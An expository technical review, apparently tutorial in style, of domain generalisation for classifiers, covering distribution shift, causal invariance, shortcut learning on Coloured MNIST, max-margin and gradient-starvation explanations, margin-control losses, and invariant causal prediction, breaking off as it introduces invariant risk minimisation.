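# Training objectives for domain generalisation and causal robustness

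## Background: data, domains and distribution shift

A classifier is a computer model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as a species to a photograph or a diagnosis to a scan. Developers build one by collecting labelled examples and adjusting the model's parameters until its average error on those examples is small. This works well when later inputs resemble the examples. Often they don't, for example because a camera is installed in another valley or a hospital buys a different scanner. Domain generalisation is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train models that stay accurate in new settings, using data only from the old ones. Many of its ideas come from the statistics of cause and effect, because researchers hope that some relations between input and label will stay the same when the setting changes.

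### A cow on a beach

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows with the labels that Clarifai, a commercial recognition service, gave them. The service labelled cows on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Its labels for the third photograph, also taken by the sea, included "mammal" but not "cow".

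Three pictures are too few to establish why the service failed, but *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a likely explanation in a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, without learning much about either animal.

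Some notation makes this exact. Write X for the input, Y for the label and f for the model. A loss ℓ(f(X), Y) is a number that measures how bad one prediction is. For classifiers it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, which comes to about 0.11 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1; the average of this loss is the cross-entropy. The risk of a model is its expected loss over the whole distribution P that the examples come from:

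R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody has P itself, only n examples from it. Developers therefore minimise the average loss on those examples, the empirical risk:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the model with the lowest value of this average. If the data come from several sources, ERM pools them.

A domain (many papers write "environment") is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one country's photographs, one hospital or one camera site. Each domain has its own risk. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two domains, with cows standing on green pasture in 80% of the cow pictures in the first and 90% in the second. Suppose also that the two sets are equally large, that cows and camels are equally common, and that camels stand on green ground in 20% of their pictures in the first domain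 and 10% in the second. The rule "green means cow" is then right 80% of the time in the first domain, 90% in the second and 85% on the pooled data. In a third domain, where only 10% of the cows and 90% of the camels stand on green, the rule is right 10% of the time.

Green ground is a shortcut feature here because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes between domains. We hope that body shape is a stable feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same in every domain considered. Whether a feature is stable depends on which domains those are. If a survey never leaves one valley, relying on grass may never cause errors.

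The gap between 80% and 90% was the only sign in the training data that grass is a shortcut, and pooling the data hides it. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise the habit of shuffling data for the same reason. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular dataset drawn from NIST, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other, which discarded the information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

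### Independent, and identically distributed

The usual case for ERM assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. Examples can be independent without being identically distributed, and vice versa.

Examples are independent if, once the distribution is known, seeing one doesn't help to predict another. Scans of the same patient are not independent. A brain MRI scan is a stack of slices, and researchers on Alzheimer's disease often treat each slice as an example. If they shuffle all the slices before splitting them, slices of the same brain land in both the training set and the test set, and a network can score well by recognising the person. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* tested this by randomising the patients' labels, so that there was nothing to learn. The networks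 still reached 95% accuracy on slices split this way, but only 50%, the level of chance, when each patient's slices stayed on one side of the split. A later review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, found that about 31% of its studies worked from slices or smaller patches. Few of the neural-network studies among them reported whether they had kept patients separate, though some may have done so without mentioning it. Wildlife cameras raise the same problem because they take bursts of up to five frames about a second apart. Beery and colleagues made sure that no burst was split between their training and validation sets.

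"Identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same distribution, including those that arrive after training. Data from a new hospital violate this assumption even if each patient appears only once. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a model trained on research scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution 3-tesla machine, then used in clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines and patients of other ages. The clinical scans differ from the training scans in image quality, in the size and appearance of the brains, and in how often each tumour type occurs.

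Splitting by patient fixes the first problem, but no split can fix the second, because all the data comes from one hospital. Researchers can measure its effect on performance by holding out whole domains. In *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021), for example, no image from a test camera appears in the training set. Castro and colleagues point out that this second problem is harder to notice once a model is in use, because new scans arrive without correct labels to check against.

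### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factorises in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y), and the standard names for distribution shift depend on which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(X) changes while P(Y | X), the label's dependence on the input, stays fixed. *Ego4OOD* (Vaseqi et al., 2026), a benchmark of first-person video, gives variations in lighting, background and viewpoint as common examples. This is in principle the mildest of the shifts, because the right answer for any given input has not changed. It can still hurt performance, because a model fitted to finite data may be good only where training inputs were common, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012, *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*).

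In label shift, also called prior or prevalence shift, the label proportions P(Y) change while P(X | Y) stays fixed. For example, a disease may become rarer but look the same on scans. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 90% of scans of sick patients and 10% of scans of healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow is sick with probability 0.9 in a study where half the patients are sick, but with probability 0.5 in a clinic where one patient in ten is sick.

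Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X) itself, so that the same input should get a different label. Castro and colleagues give the example of two centres that grade the same image on different scales. They see no clear remedy without explicit assumptions about how the scales differ, and suggest that someone may have to relabel part of the data. Label shift also changes P(Y | X), from 0.9 to 0.5 in the example above, but that change follows entirely from the new label proportions, and a developer who knows them can correct for it.

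Telling the shifts apart matters in practice. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that correcting for label shift when the real cause is covariate shift may make a model's predicted probabilities much less reliable. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes compound shifts, in which P(X) and P(Y | X) change together, that a remedy designed for either alone cannot address. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) points out that the definition of concept shift is problematic when the two domains have no inputs in common. For example, if no training hospital could have produced the new hospital's images, there is no shared input at which to compare the labels.

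The type of shift depends on which features one conditions on. The cow on the beach is an example of covariate shift given the whole photograph, because the ground doesn't change whether the animal is a cow. But it is concept shift for a model that uses only the colour of the ground, because in the numbers above, the probability of "cow" given "green" falls from 0.85 on the pooled data to 0.10 in the third country. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2018) builds on this by assuming only that the label's dependence on some subset of the features stays fixed, which is weaker and more believable than assuming covariate shift for all of them.

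### With and without data from the new domain

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, define the problem by what the developer has. In domain generalisation that is labelled data from several training domains and nothing from the test domain. In domain adaptation the developer also has some data from the new domain, most often without labels. A hospital that hands over a thousand of its own unlabelled scans before the model goes live has posed an adaptation problem. A manufacturer whose device will go to hospitals it has never dealt with faces a generalisation problem. (Papers do not always keep to these names: Beery and colleagues call prediction at new camera sites an instance of domain adaptation, though they train on no images from those sites.)

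A developer who has the thousand scans can see how the inputs have changed and, under covariate shift, give more weight to the training examples that resemble those scans. Without the scans, the developer has to assume that something carries over from the training domains to the test domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that one can use training data to test whether a relation is the same in all the training domains, but not whether it also holds in the test domain. They believe that no nontrivial statement about domain generalisation is possible without an assumption of this type.

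### Causes and interventions

The most developed explanation of why a relation should carry over to a new domain is causal. A causal graph is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A is a direct cause of B, meaning that forcing A to different values, with all else equal, changes the likelihood of B. An intervention is a forced change that sets a variable, or its distribution, regardless of the variable's usual causes. Good prediction does not imply anything about the effects of interventions. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of the correlation between storks and human births, which may help a statistician predict the birth rate but does not imply that a government could raise it by importing storks.

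An effect's mechanism is the process that produces it from its causes. Castro and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who decides from a scan whether to refer a patient for a biopsy. The radiologist follows guidelines and judgement in referring a patient with a suspicious pattern, and this does not depend on how common such patterns are. If the clinic starts to see sicker patients, the scans change, but the way the radiologist decides need not. Schölkopf and colleagues assume more generally that the mechanism contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

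A small model from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what follows for prediction. Its graph is X₁ → Y → X₂, so X₁ is a cause of the target and X₂ an effect of it:

- X₁ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ².
- Y is X₁ plus fresh noise with variance σ².
- X₂ is Y plus fresh noise with variance 1.

There are two training domains, one with σ² = 10 and one with σ² = 20. The best linear predictor of Y in each has these weights:

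| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 on X₁, 0.91 on X₂ | 0.05 on X₁, 0.95 on X₂ |

Predicting Y from both X₁ and X₂ is far more accurate in training. In the first domain, the mean squared error is about 0.9 with both inputs and 10 with X₁ alone. But the weights differ between domains, and nearly all the weight is on X₂, which is an effect of Y. If an intervention sets X₂ to one million, the prediction from both inputs rises above 900,000, while Y and the prediction from X₁ alone do not change.

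This protection has conditions. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) shows that the distribution of a target Y given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on other variables, provided that nobody intervenes on Y. If a hospital adopts a new grading scale, for example, the mechanism that produces the label has changed, and a perfect causal model of the old labels will give wrong answers. The result can fail if a direct cause is left out or a hidden variable influences Y. This version of the result also requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues let the size of the noise vary within limits, so in their example only the average of Y given X₁ is fixed.

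In image data, the label often causes the image. A writer's intention to write a 7 causes the picture of a 7, and a melanoma causes the lesion's appearance. The stable mechanism is then P(X | Y), and P(Y | X) changes whenever the label proportions change. Castro and colleagues suggest testing the causal direction by asking whether editing the image could have changed the label. Editing could not have changed a biopsy result, but it could have changed a doctor's visual verdict of "suspicious". A stable feature can therefore be an effect of the label, as a cow's shape is an effect of its being a cow. Because pixels also don't come with a ready-made causal graph, researchers who work with images mostly look for relations that stay the same across domains, without specifying a graph.

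### Kinds of evidence

Both mathematics and experiments can help determine whether another training objective would do better than ERM. A theorem is certain given its assumptions, but in domain generalisation these must include an assumption about the unseen domain. In experiments with planted shortcuts, researchers construct the domains, so they know beforehand which features will generalise, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe of synthetic datasets. Such experiments can show that a method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold. Benchmarks of natural images allow researchers to compare methods on equal terms, but a tie is ambiguous because the new method may have failed or the data may have contained no harmful shortcut. Studies of real shifts can help resolve that ambiguity by measuring what changes from one place or year to another. Experiments on language models and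 learning agents test whether ideas from small classifiers transfer to other kinds of system. Observing deployed systems, including those in hospitals, comes closest to measuring what users care about but has the weakest controls, because several things have usually changed at once when accuracy drops.

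## What cross-entropy training assumes and which features it selects

Cross-entropy is a sensible loss for a classifier because the model with the lowest expected cross-entropy gives every label its true probability under the training distribution. These probabilities can differ in a new domain, so a model can reach the minimum and still fail there. Even when the minimising model would work in the new domain, many other models have almost the same training loss, and training may end at one that fails.

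### The quantity that training minimises

Let q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to label y for input x. With cross-entropy as the loss, the risk on the training distribution P is

L(q) = E[−log q(Y | X)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Adding and subtracting log P(Y | X) inside the average splits the loss of each example into two terms:

−log q(Y | X) = −log P(Y | X) + log [P(Y | X) / q(Y | X)].

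The average of the first term is the conditional entropy H(Y | X), which measures how uncertain the label remains once the input is known. The model does not appear in it. For a given input x, the average of the second term over the labels is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(y | x) · log [P(y | x) / q(y | x)], which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct ones. Together,

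L(q) = H(Y | X) + E[KL(P(· | X) ‖ q(· | X))].

Suppose 70% of the patients with a certain scan result are sick and the model assigns each a 90% probability of being sick. The expected loss on these patients is 0.765 (with natural logarithms), of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.154 is divergence. If the model assigned 70% instead, the divergence would be zero and the loss would be 0.611, the lowest possible for a model given only this scan result.

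The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Training therefore pushes q towards P(Y | X), but only at inputs that occur in the training distribution, and most strongly at the common ones. If a model uses only some feature of the input, the same derivation applies with that feature in place of X, so the lowest loss the model can reach is the conditional entropy of the label given the feature. Cross-entropy thus ranks features by how much information they give about the label in the training data, regardless of whether the relation holds elsewhere.

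### What the i.i.d. assumption adds

We can compute the average of −log q for any list of labelled examples, however they were collected. The i.i.d. assumption matters only when we take a low average as evidence that the model will perform well in deployment. Independence supports the claim that the sample average is close to the expected loss, and identical distribution supports the claim that the expected loss will be the same in deployment.

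Take a fixed model and 5,000 scans, 50 from each of 100 patients. Let σ² be the variance of the loss on a single scan, and suppose that the losses on two scans of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. For N scans with m per patient and a within-patient correlation r, the variance of the average loss is

(σ²/N) · [1 + (m − 1)·r].

The factor in brackets is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the average is as precise as one from 5,000/25.5 ≈ 196 independent scans. Its standard error is about five times what a developer would report after treating all 5,000 scans as independent. Taking more scans of the same 100 patients hardly helps, because the effective number of independent scans can never exceed 100/0.5 = 200. One scan from each of 5,000 patients would give an effective number of 5,000. The dependence makes the estimate noisier but does not by itself bias it.

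No amount of training data removes the error that comes from a change of distribution. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) writes the risk under a deployment distribution Q as the risk under the training distribution P plus a term for the change of distribution. Decomposing the cross-entropy loss shows what this term contains, because the deployment loss is the conditional entropy under Q plus the average divergence between Q's label probabilities and the model's. A perfectly trained model has P's label probabilities, so its avoidable loss in deployment is the average divergence between Q(Y | X) and P(Y | X). Under covariate shift these two conditional distributions are the same, and the perfect model stays optimal, provided that every deployment input could also have occurred in training.

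*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) proves a related result for images. In its model of the data, causal factors (such as the animal's shape) determine the label, while the image also depends on non-causal factors (such as the background). Only the joint distribution of these factors changes between domains. A predictor that minimises the expected cross-entropy in the training domain also minimises it in a new domain if its output does not change when only the non-causal factors change, the training domain contains every value of the causal factors that the new domain contains, and different causal factors almost always produce different images.

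So minimising cross-entropy can be part of a correct method. But ERM targets only the first of these conditions, and the paper acknowledges that the second, about non-causal factors, is hard to verify or fully meet.

### When the shortcut lowers the training loss

Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset, Coloured MNIST, in which a shortcut is more informative than the stable feature. The construction is simple enough to work out by hand:

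- Handwritten digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 the other.
- A random 25% of the labels are then flipped, so even a perfect reader of digits is right only 75% of the time.
- Each digit is coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the final label 90% of the time in the first training domain, 80% in the second and 10% in the test domain.

Shape is the stable feature and colour is the shortcut. These calculations assume that the two labels are equally common, the training domains are equally large and the model reads every digit correctly. The best predictor from shape alone assigns probability 0.75 to the label that the shape indicates. Its loss is −0.75·log 0.75 − 0.25·log 0.25 = 0.562 in every domain. Colour agrees with the label 85% of the time on the pooled data, so the best predictor from colour alone assigns probability 0.85 to the label that the colour indicates.

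Colour and shape err independently given the label, so a predictor that uses both multiplies their odds, by Bayes' rule. Shape gives odds of 3 to 1 and colour gives odds of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67 to 1. When they agree, the odds are 17 to 1, a probability of 0.94. When they disagree, the odds are 5.67/3 ≈ 1.89 to 1 in favour of colour, a probability of 0.65.

| Features used | Loss, first training domain | Loss, second training domain | Mean training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
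|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 75% | 75% |
| Colour | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.423 | 1.724 | 85% | 10% |
| Both | 0.286 | 0.423 | 0.354 | 1.381 | 85% | 10% |

The optimal pooled predictor follows colour whenever the two features disagree, so it makes the same decisions as a predictor that uses only colour. Its test loss is about twice the 0.693 of a coin toss. The test domain is not intrinsically hard, since a model that predicted its true label probabilities would have a loss of 0.277 there, lower than any predictor in the table has in any domain. The remaining 1.10 of the optimal predictor's test loss is the divergence between how colour relates to the label in training and in the test domain.

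More data or a better optimiser can't fix this, because both bring the model closer to the predictor in the last row. Replacing cross-entropy with the squared error of the probabilities doesn't fix it either, because that loss has the same optimum. However, if colour had agreed with the label less than 75% of the time on the pooled data, the optimal predictor would have followed shape whenever shape and colour disagreed, and kept its 75% accuracy in the test domain.

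Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trained a real network on this dataset with plain cross-entropy, and it reached 91.1% accuracy in training and 23.7% in the test domain. Because no rule based on colour and shape can exceed 85% in training, the network had presumably memorised some of the flipped labels. A similar network trained on grey images reached 73.0% in the test domain, close to the ceiling of 75%. Networks trained with two objectives that compare the training domains reached 67% and 69% there, though the researchers tuned all methods on the test domain.

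### When a stable feature already determines the label

Coloured MNIST makes the shortcut useful by corrupting the labels, but in many image tasks the stable feature predicts the label much better than it does there. Whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond depends on the hair, and the person's gender adds no information once the hair is visible. In such a task, P(Y | X) is the same in training and deployment, and a model can drive its cross-entropy to zero with the stable feature alone. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask why plain training still produces models that rely on the shortcut.

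They study the question in an artificial task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A shortcut z equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise. There are also d − 2 noise variables δ, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The input is

x = (B·z, y, δ),

so its second coordinate is the label itself, and a model that reads only that coordinate is always right. The constant B, which is larger than 1, makes the shortcut numerically larger than the stable feature, so that its weight grows faster during training. Puli and colleagues chose this to match findings that networks usually learn shortcuts first. The shortcut agrees with the label with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the test domain.

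With d = 300 and B = 10, a linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but its test accuracy stayed under 40% even after 50,000 passes through the data. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the others. It had evidently used the shortcut to fit most of the training examples and used noise to fit the rest, where the shortcut was wrong. The model had 300 weights, fewer than its 1,000 training examples, so it was not overparameterised, although researchers often blame shortcut learning on overparameterisation.

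The alternative solution depends on the noise. A linear model that received only the two informative coordinates would have to give the stable feature more influence than the shortcut to classify the leftover examples correctly.

### The max-margin explanation

With labels of +1 and −1, the margin of an example is m = y·f(x), where f(x) is the model's score, and the cross-entropy of that example is

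ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

The cross-entropy loss on an example falls towards zero as its margin m grows but never reaches it. If a weight vector w classifies every training example correctly, doubling w doubles every margin and lowers the loss. Many directions of w separate the training data, and the loss tends to zero along each of them, so we cannot infer from a near-zero loss which direction training took.

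Puli and colleagues use an earlier theorem to settle this. On data that some linear model separates, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the direction of the max-margin solution, the w that solves

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ·(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This happens because ℓ(m) is close to e^(−m) when margins are large. An example with a margin of 10 contributes about 148 times as much loss as one with a margin of 15, so almost all the remaining loss comes from the examples with the smallest margins. For a weight vector of a given length, the loss is therefore lowest when the smallest margin is as large as possible.

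The max-margin solution is the shortest vector that meets the constraints, so one can compare the two candidate strategies by their lengths. Using only the stable feature takes a weight of 1 on the second coordinate, for a squared length of 1. The alternative puts a weight of 1/B on the shortcut. This gives a margin of 1 to each example where the shortcut agrees with the label, and −1 to each of the k leftover examples, which therefore need another 2. The noise can supply it. If the noise weights are 2/d times the sum of yᵢδᵢ over the leftover examples, each leftover example gains about 2, because its own noise vector has a squared length of about d. The other examples change little when d is large compared with k, since their noise is unrelated to the sum. The squared length of this solution is about

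1/B² + 4k/d.

With B = 10 and 100 dimensions per leftover example, that is about 0.05, a twentieth of the squared length of the stable solution.

Puli and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, with high probability, the max-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples are leftover ones, d is large enough relative to k, and B is large enough relative to √(d/k). Such a model classifies at most half of the leftover test examples correctly. A corollary extends the result to models with fewer weights than training examples. Giving the leftover examples more weight in the loss would not help in this setting, because the max-margin constraints stay the same.

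The theorem proves that the effect exists, but it does not cover the simulation. It requires the dimension d to exceed C₁·k·log(3n), where k is the number of leftover examples, n is the total number of examples, and C₁ is about 5.6 million with the values used in the proof. Even with a single leftover example, the corollary then requires more than 100 million training examples. Better constants might reduce this number, but the simpler estimate above doesn't fit the simulation either. With about 100 leftover examples in 300 dimensions, 1/B² + 4k/d is about 1.34. Because this is more than 1, the shortcut solution constructed in the proof would be longer than the stable one.

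The simulated model may not have reached the max-margin solution, because gradient descent approaches that direction very slowly and the factor of 10 favours the shortcut early in training. Puli and colleagues also report a run with 200 dimensions in which plain training reached 100% test accuracy, although the model still put some weight on the shortcut. The simulation is good evidence that plain training can produce a model that relies on a shortcut when a perfect stable feature is available, but it is weaker evidence that the max-margin solution caused that reliance in the simulation.

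Ordinary regularisation did not solve the problem. Puli and colleagues penalised the squared length of the weights in an 800-dimensional version. The best setting they describe reached about 50% test accuracy, and stronger penalties did worse. With B = 10, the shortcut needs a tenth of the stable feature's weight to have the same effect on the score, so a tight limit on the weights favours the shortcut. A network with one hidden layer of 200 units also failed to exceed 50%.

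### Losses that aim for equal margins

A predictor that uses only a perfect stable feature can give every example the same margin, but the max-margin problem only requires each margin to be at least 1. Puli and colleagues therefore propose "margin control", a family of losses that fall until the margin reaches some point and rise beyond it. In the four versions below, ℓ(m) is as before, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the developer chooses the positive constants T, u and λ.

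| Loss | Formula for one example | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | ℓ(m·(1 − σ(m/T))) | 1.278·T |
| σ-stitch | ℓ(m) if m ≤ u, and ℓ(2u − m) if m > u | u |
| Marg-log | ℓ(m) + λ·log(1 + m²) | about 2.65 if λ = 0.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λ·m² | about 1.18 if λ = 0.1 |

For σ-damp, the paper's main text gives the best margin as 0.278·T, which is the value of the damped margin, m·(1 − σ(m/T)), at the optimum. Pezeshki and colleagues derived the fourth loss from a different argument.

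Equal margins select the stable feature because they force the weight on the shortcut to zero. Let w_z be the weight on the shortcut coordinate and w_y the weight on the stable one. Ignoring noise, the margin is w_y + B·w_z where the shortcut agrees with the label and w_y − B·w_z where it doesn't, so the two are equal only if w_z is zero. The noise weights could make up the difference, but only if they did so exactly for every example. In the simulation that means solving 1,000 equations with 300 unknowns, and with random noise the only solution is to put all the weight on the stable feature. Puli and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that this holds with probability 1 whenever there are fewer dimensions than examples. In their simulations of the linear task, the margin-control losses raised test accuracy to 100% or nearly so, and they also improved on plain training on image and text data.

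Both conditions of the theorem matter. If there are more dimensions than examples, many solutions have equal margins, and some of them use the shortcut and the noise. Another criterion, such as a penalty on the weights, is then needed to select among them. This applies to large neural networks, so the theorem is a reason to use margin control on them but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

The stable feature must also predict the label perfectly. On Coloured MNIST, a predictor that uses only shape has a positive margin on 75% of the examples and a negative one on the other 25%, and a model could equalise the margins only by memorising the flipped labels. Real datasets fall somewhere between these two cases. Puli and colleagues found mislabelled photographs in CelebA, the celebrity dataset used for the hair-colour task, and some comments in their text dataset have ambiguous labels. In each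 of their three real datasets, more than 75% of the examples also had the same label. They worried that equal margins would then lead the model to predict that label for every example, so they gave each label its own settings, which developers have to tune.

### Simplicity bias and gradient starvation

Max-margin bias is one of several explanations for why training selects some features and neglects others. An older one is simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. One piece is enough if all the positive examples lie to the right of all the negative ones, while five alternating bands of positive and negative examples require four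 pieces.

Shah and colleagues built datasets with one simple feature and many complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. They then trained networks and shuffled the values of one set of features across examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features left their predictions essentially unchanged. On composite images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, the networks likewise used the digit and ignored the vehicle. In another dataset, noise limited the simple feature to 95% accuracy, while the complex features still gave 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature, so simplicity bias lowered their accuracy on data from the training distribution too.

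In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) prove that if one direction in the input separates the classes, networks with one hidden layer depend mainly on that direction, however many complex features are also available. They also found that networks trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of water and land birds on water or land backgrounds, depend on only a few directions in the input. This alone does not show that those directions describe the background rather than the bird.

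Pezeshki and colleagues propose a mechanism they call gradient starvation. The size of the gradient of ℓ(m) is 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 but only 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once a quickly learned feature has given most examples a large margin, those examples contribute almost nothing to further updates, and the remaining features receive too little gradient to develop. In a two-dimensional example, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the two classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could barely separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary and ignored one coordinate. Neither longer training nor several standard regularisers changed this.

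In the formal definition, each feature has a strength s, and z* is the network's response to that feature at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i lowers the final response to j, that is, if dz*ⱼ/d(sᵢ²) < 0. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one under three main assumptions: the network is so wide that its output is approximately linear in its parameters, there are two classes, and the two features overlap slightly across examples. Their spectral decoupling penalty removes the interaction between features from the equations of this model. They also point out that if the dominant feature still works in deployment, starvation can be useful because ignoring weaker features protects the network from overfitting.

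Puli and colleagues object to both explanations. In their artificial task, the shortcut and the stable feature are both linear, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' definition, which therefore can't explain a preference for one of them. They also argue that simplicity bias describes only early training and doesn't explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. They show that the proof of gradient starvation relies on assumptions that make the inner product of any two training examples close to zero. In their task with B = 10, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have an inner product of 101 plus noise. The theorem therefore can't explain why spectral decoupling works there, although something similar could still occur when its assumptions don't hold.

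The claim about early training looks doubtful for neural networks. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports an experiment with composite images in which accuracy under a shifted distribution did not rise late in training. The paper suggests that the bias can last because the network may effectively forget other features if the simple ones are enough to classify the whole training set.

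Max-margin bias is hard to reconcile with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks learned a boundary close to the data even though using all the features would have given a much larger margin. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which is that a network can maximise the margin in its internal representation while leaving only a small margin in input space. In a linear model the two spaces are the same, so a result about linear models may not carry over to a deep network that builds its own features.

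Gradient starvation and the argument for equal margins are both reasons to use spectral decoupling, so its success doesn't favour either explanation. What the network learns under the penalty is more informative. Pezeshki and colleagues trained one network on Coloured MNIST with spectral decoupling and another with plain cross-entropy, then tested both on coloured images with the digits removed. Each was right 9.4% of the time in the test domain, so both had learned the misleading colour rule. The network trained with plain cross-entropy was almost certain of its colour-based answers, while the one trained with spectral decoupling was unsure enough for the digit, when present, to outweigh the colour. With digits present, the spectral decoupling network reached about 67% accuracy. Spectral decoupling had therefore left the shortcut in place but stopped it from crowding out the stable feature.

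## Objectives that require one predictor to fit every domain

The losses in the previous section do not use information about which domain each example came from, although this information can reveal a shortcut. In Coloured MNIST, for example, colour agrees with the label more often in one training domain than in the other, while shape agrees equally often in both. The methods below use such comparisons to look for one predictor that fits every training domain, and they differ mainly in how they define fit.

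### Invariant causal prediction

The oldest of these methods is invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters and colleagues designed to find the direct causes of a target Y among a set of measured variables. It has three steps:

1. For every subset of the variables, fit a regression of Y on that subset.
2. Test whether the regression weights and the distribution of the errors are the same in every domain, and reject the subset if they are not.
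3. Return the variables that belong to all the accepted subsets.

The graph X₁ → Y → X₂ from the first section shows why the last step takes an intersection. Suppose that the variance of X₁ is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, while the noise in Y has variance 10 and the noise in X₂ has variance 1 in both. With unlimited data, the four possible subsets give these results:

| Subset | Weights, first domain | Weights, second domain | Error variance in each domain | Result |
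|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither variable | none | none | 20 and 30 | Rejected |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 10 | Accepted |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.968 | 0.952 and 0.968 | Rejected |
| Both | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.91 | Accepted |

The subset with both variables passes because no domain so far has changed how Y produces X₂. A predictor that used X₂ would fail if a later domain changed this. Only X₁ belongs to both accepted subsets, so ICP returns X₁, the true cause.

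The guarantee holds because the set of true causes is itself one of the subsets tested, and a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. Whenever the test accepts it, the intersection of the accepted subsets can contain only true causes. So with probability at least 95%, every variable ICP returns is a true cause, however many subsets it tests.

ICP may, however, identify no causes. With a few hundred examples per domain, the test would usually fail to detect the small difference between 0.952 and 0.968, so it would accept X₂ alone. That subset shares no variables with X₁ alone, so the intersection would be empty. The intersection is also empty if there is only one domain, because then the subset with no variables passes. Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can recover all the causes in linear Gaussian models if, for example, each input variable is the only one intervened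 on in some domain.

ICP doesn't scale to images. Thirty variables have more than a billion subsets, and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have about 10²³⁶. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or discarding most variables beforehand. But the main problem, which a faster search would not solve, is that single pixels are the wrong variables. A pixel that shows part of a cow in one photograph may show sky in another, so no fixed subset of pixels has a stable relation to the label. Arjovsky and colleagues say that causation presumably happens between the real-world concepts the camera captured, so a method has to find those concepts in the pixels first.

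### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed to learn the features instead of selecting them. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With Rᵉ for the risk in domain e, the problem is to

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w having the lowest possible risk on the features Φ in each training domain separately.

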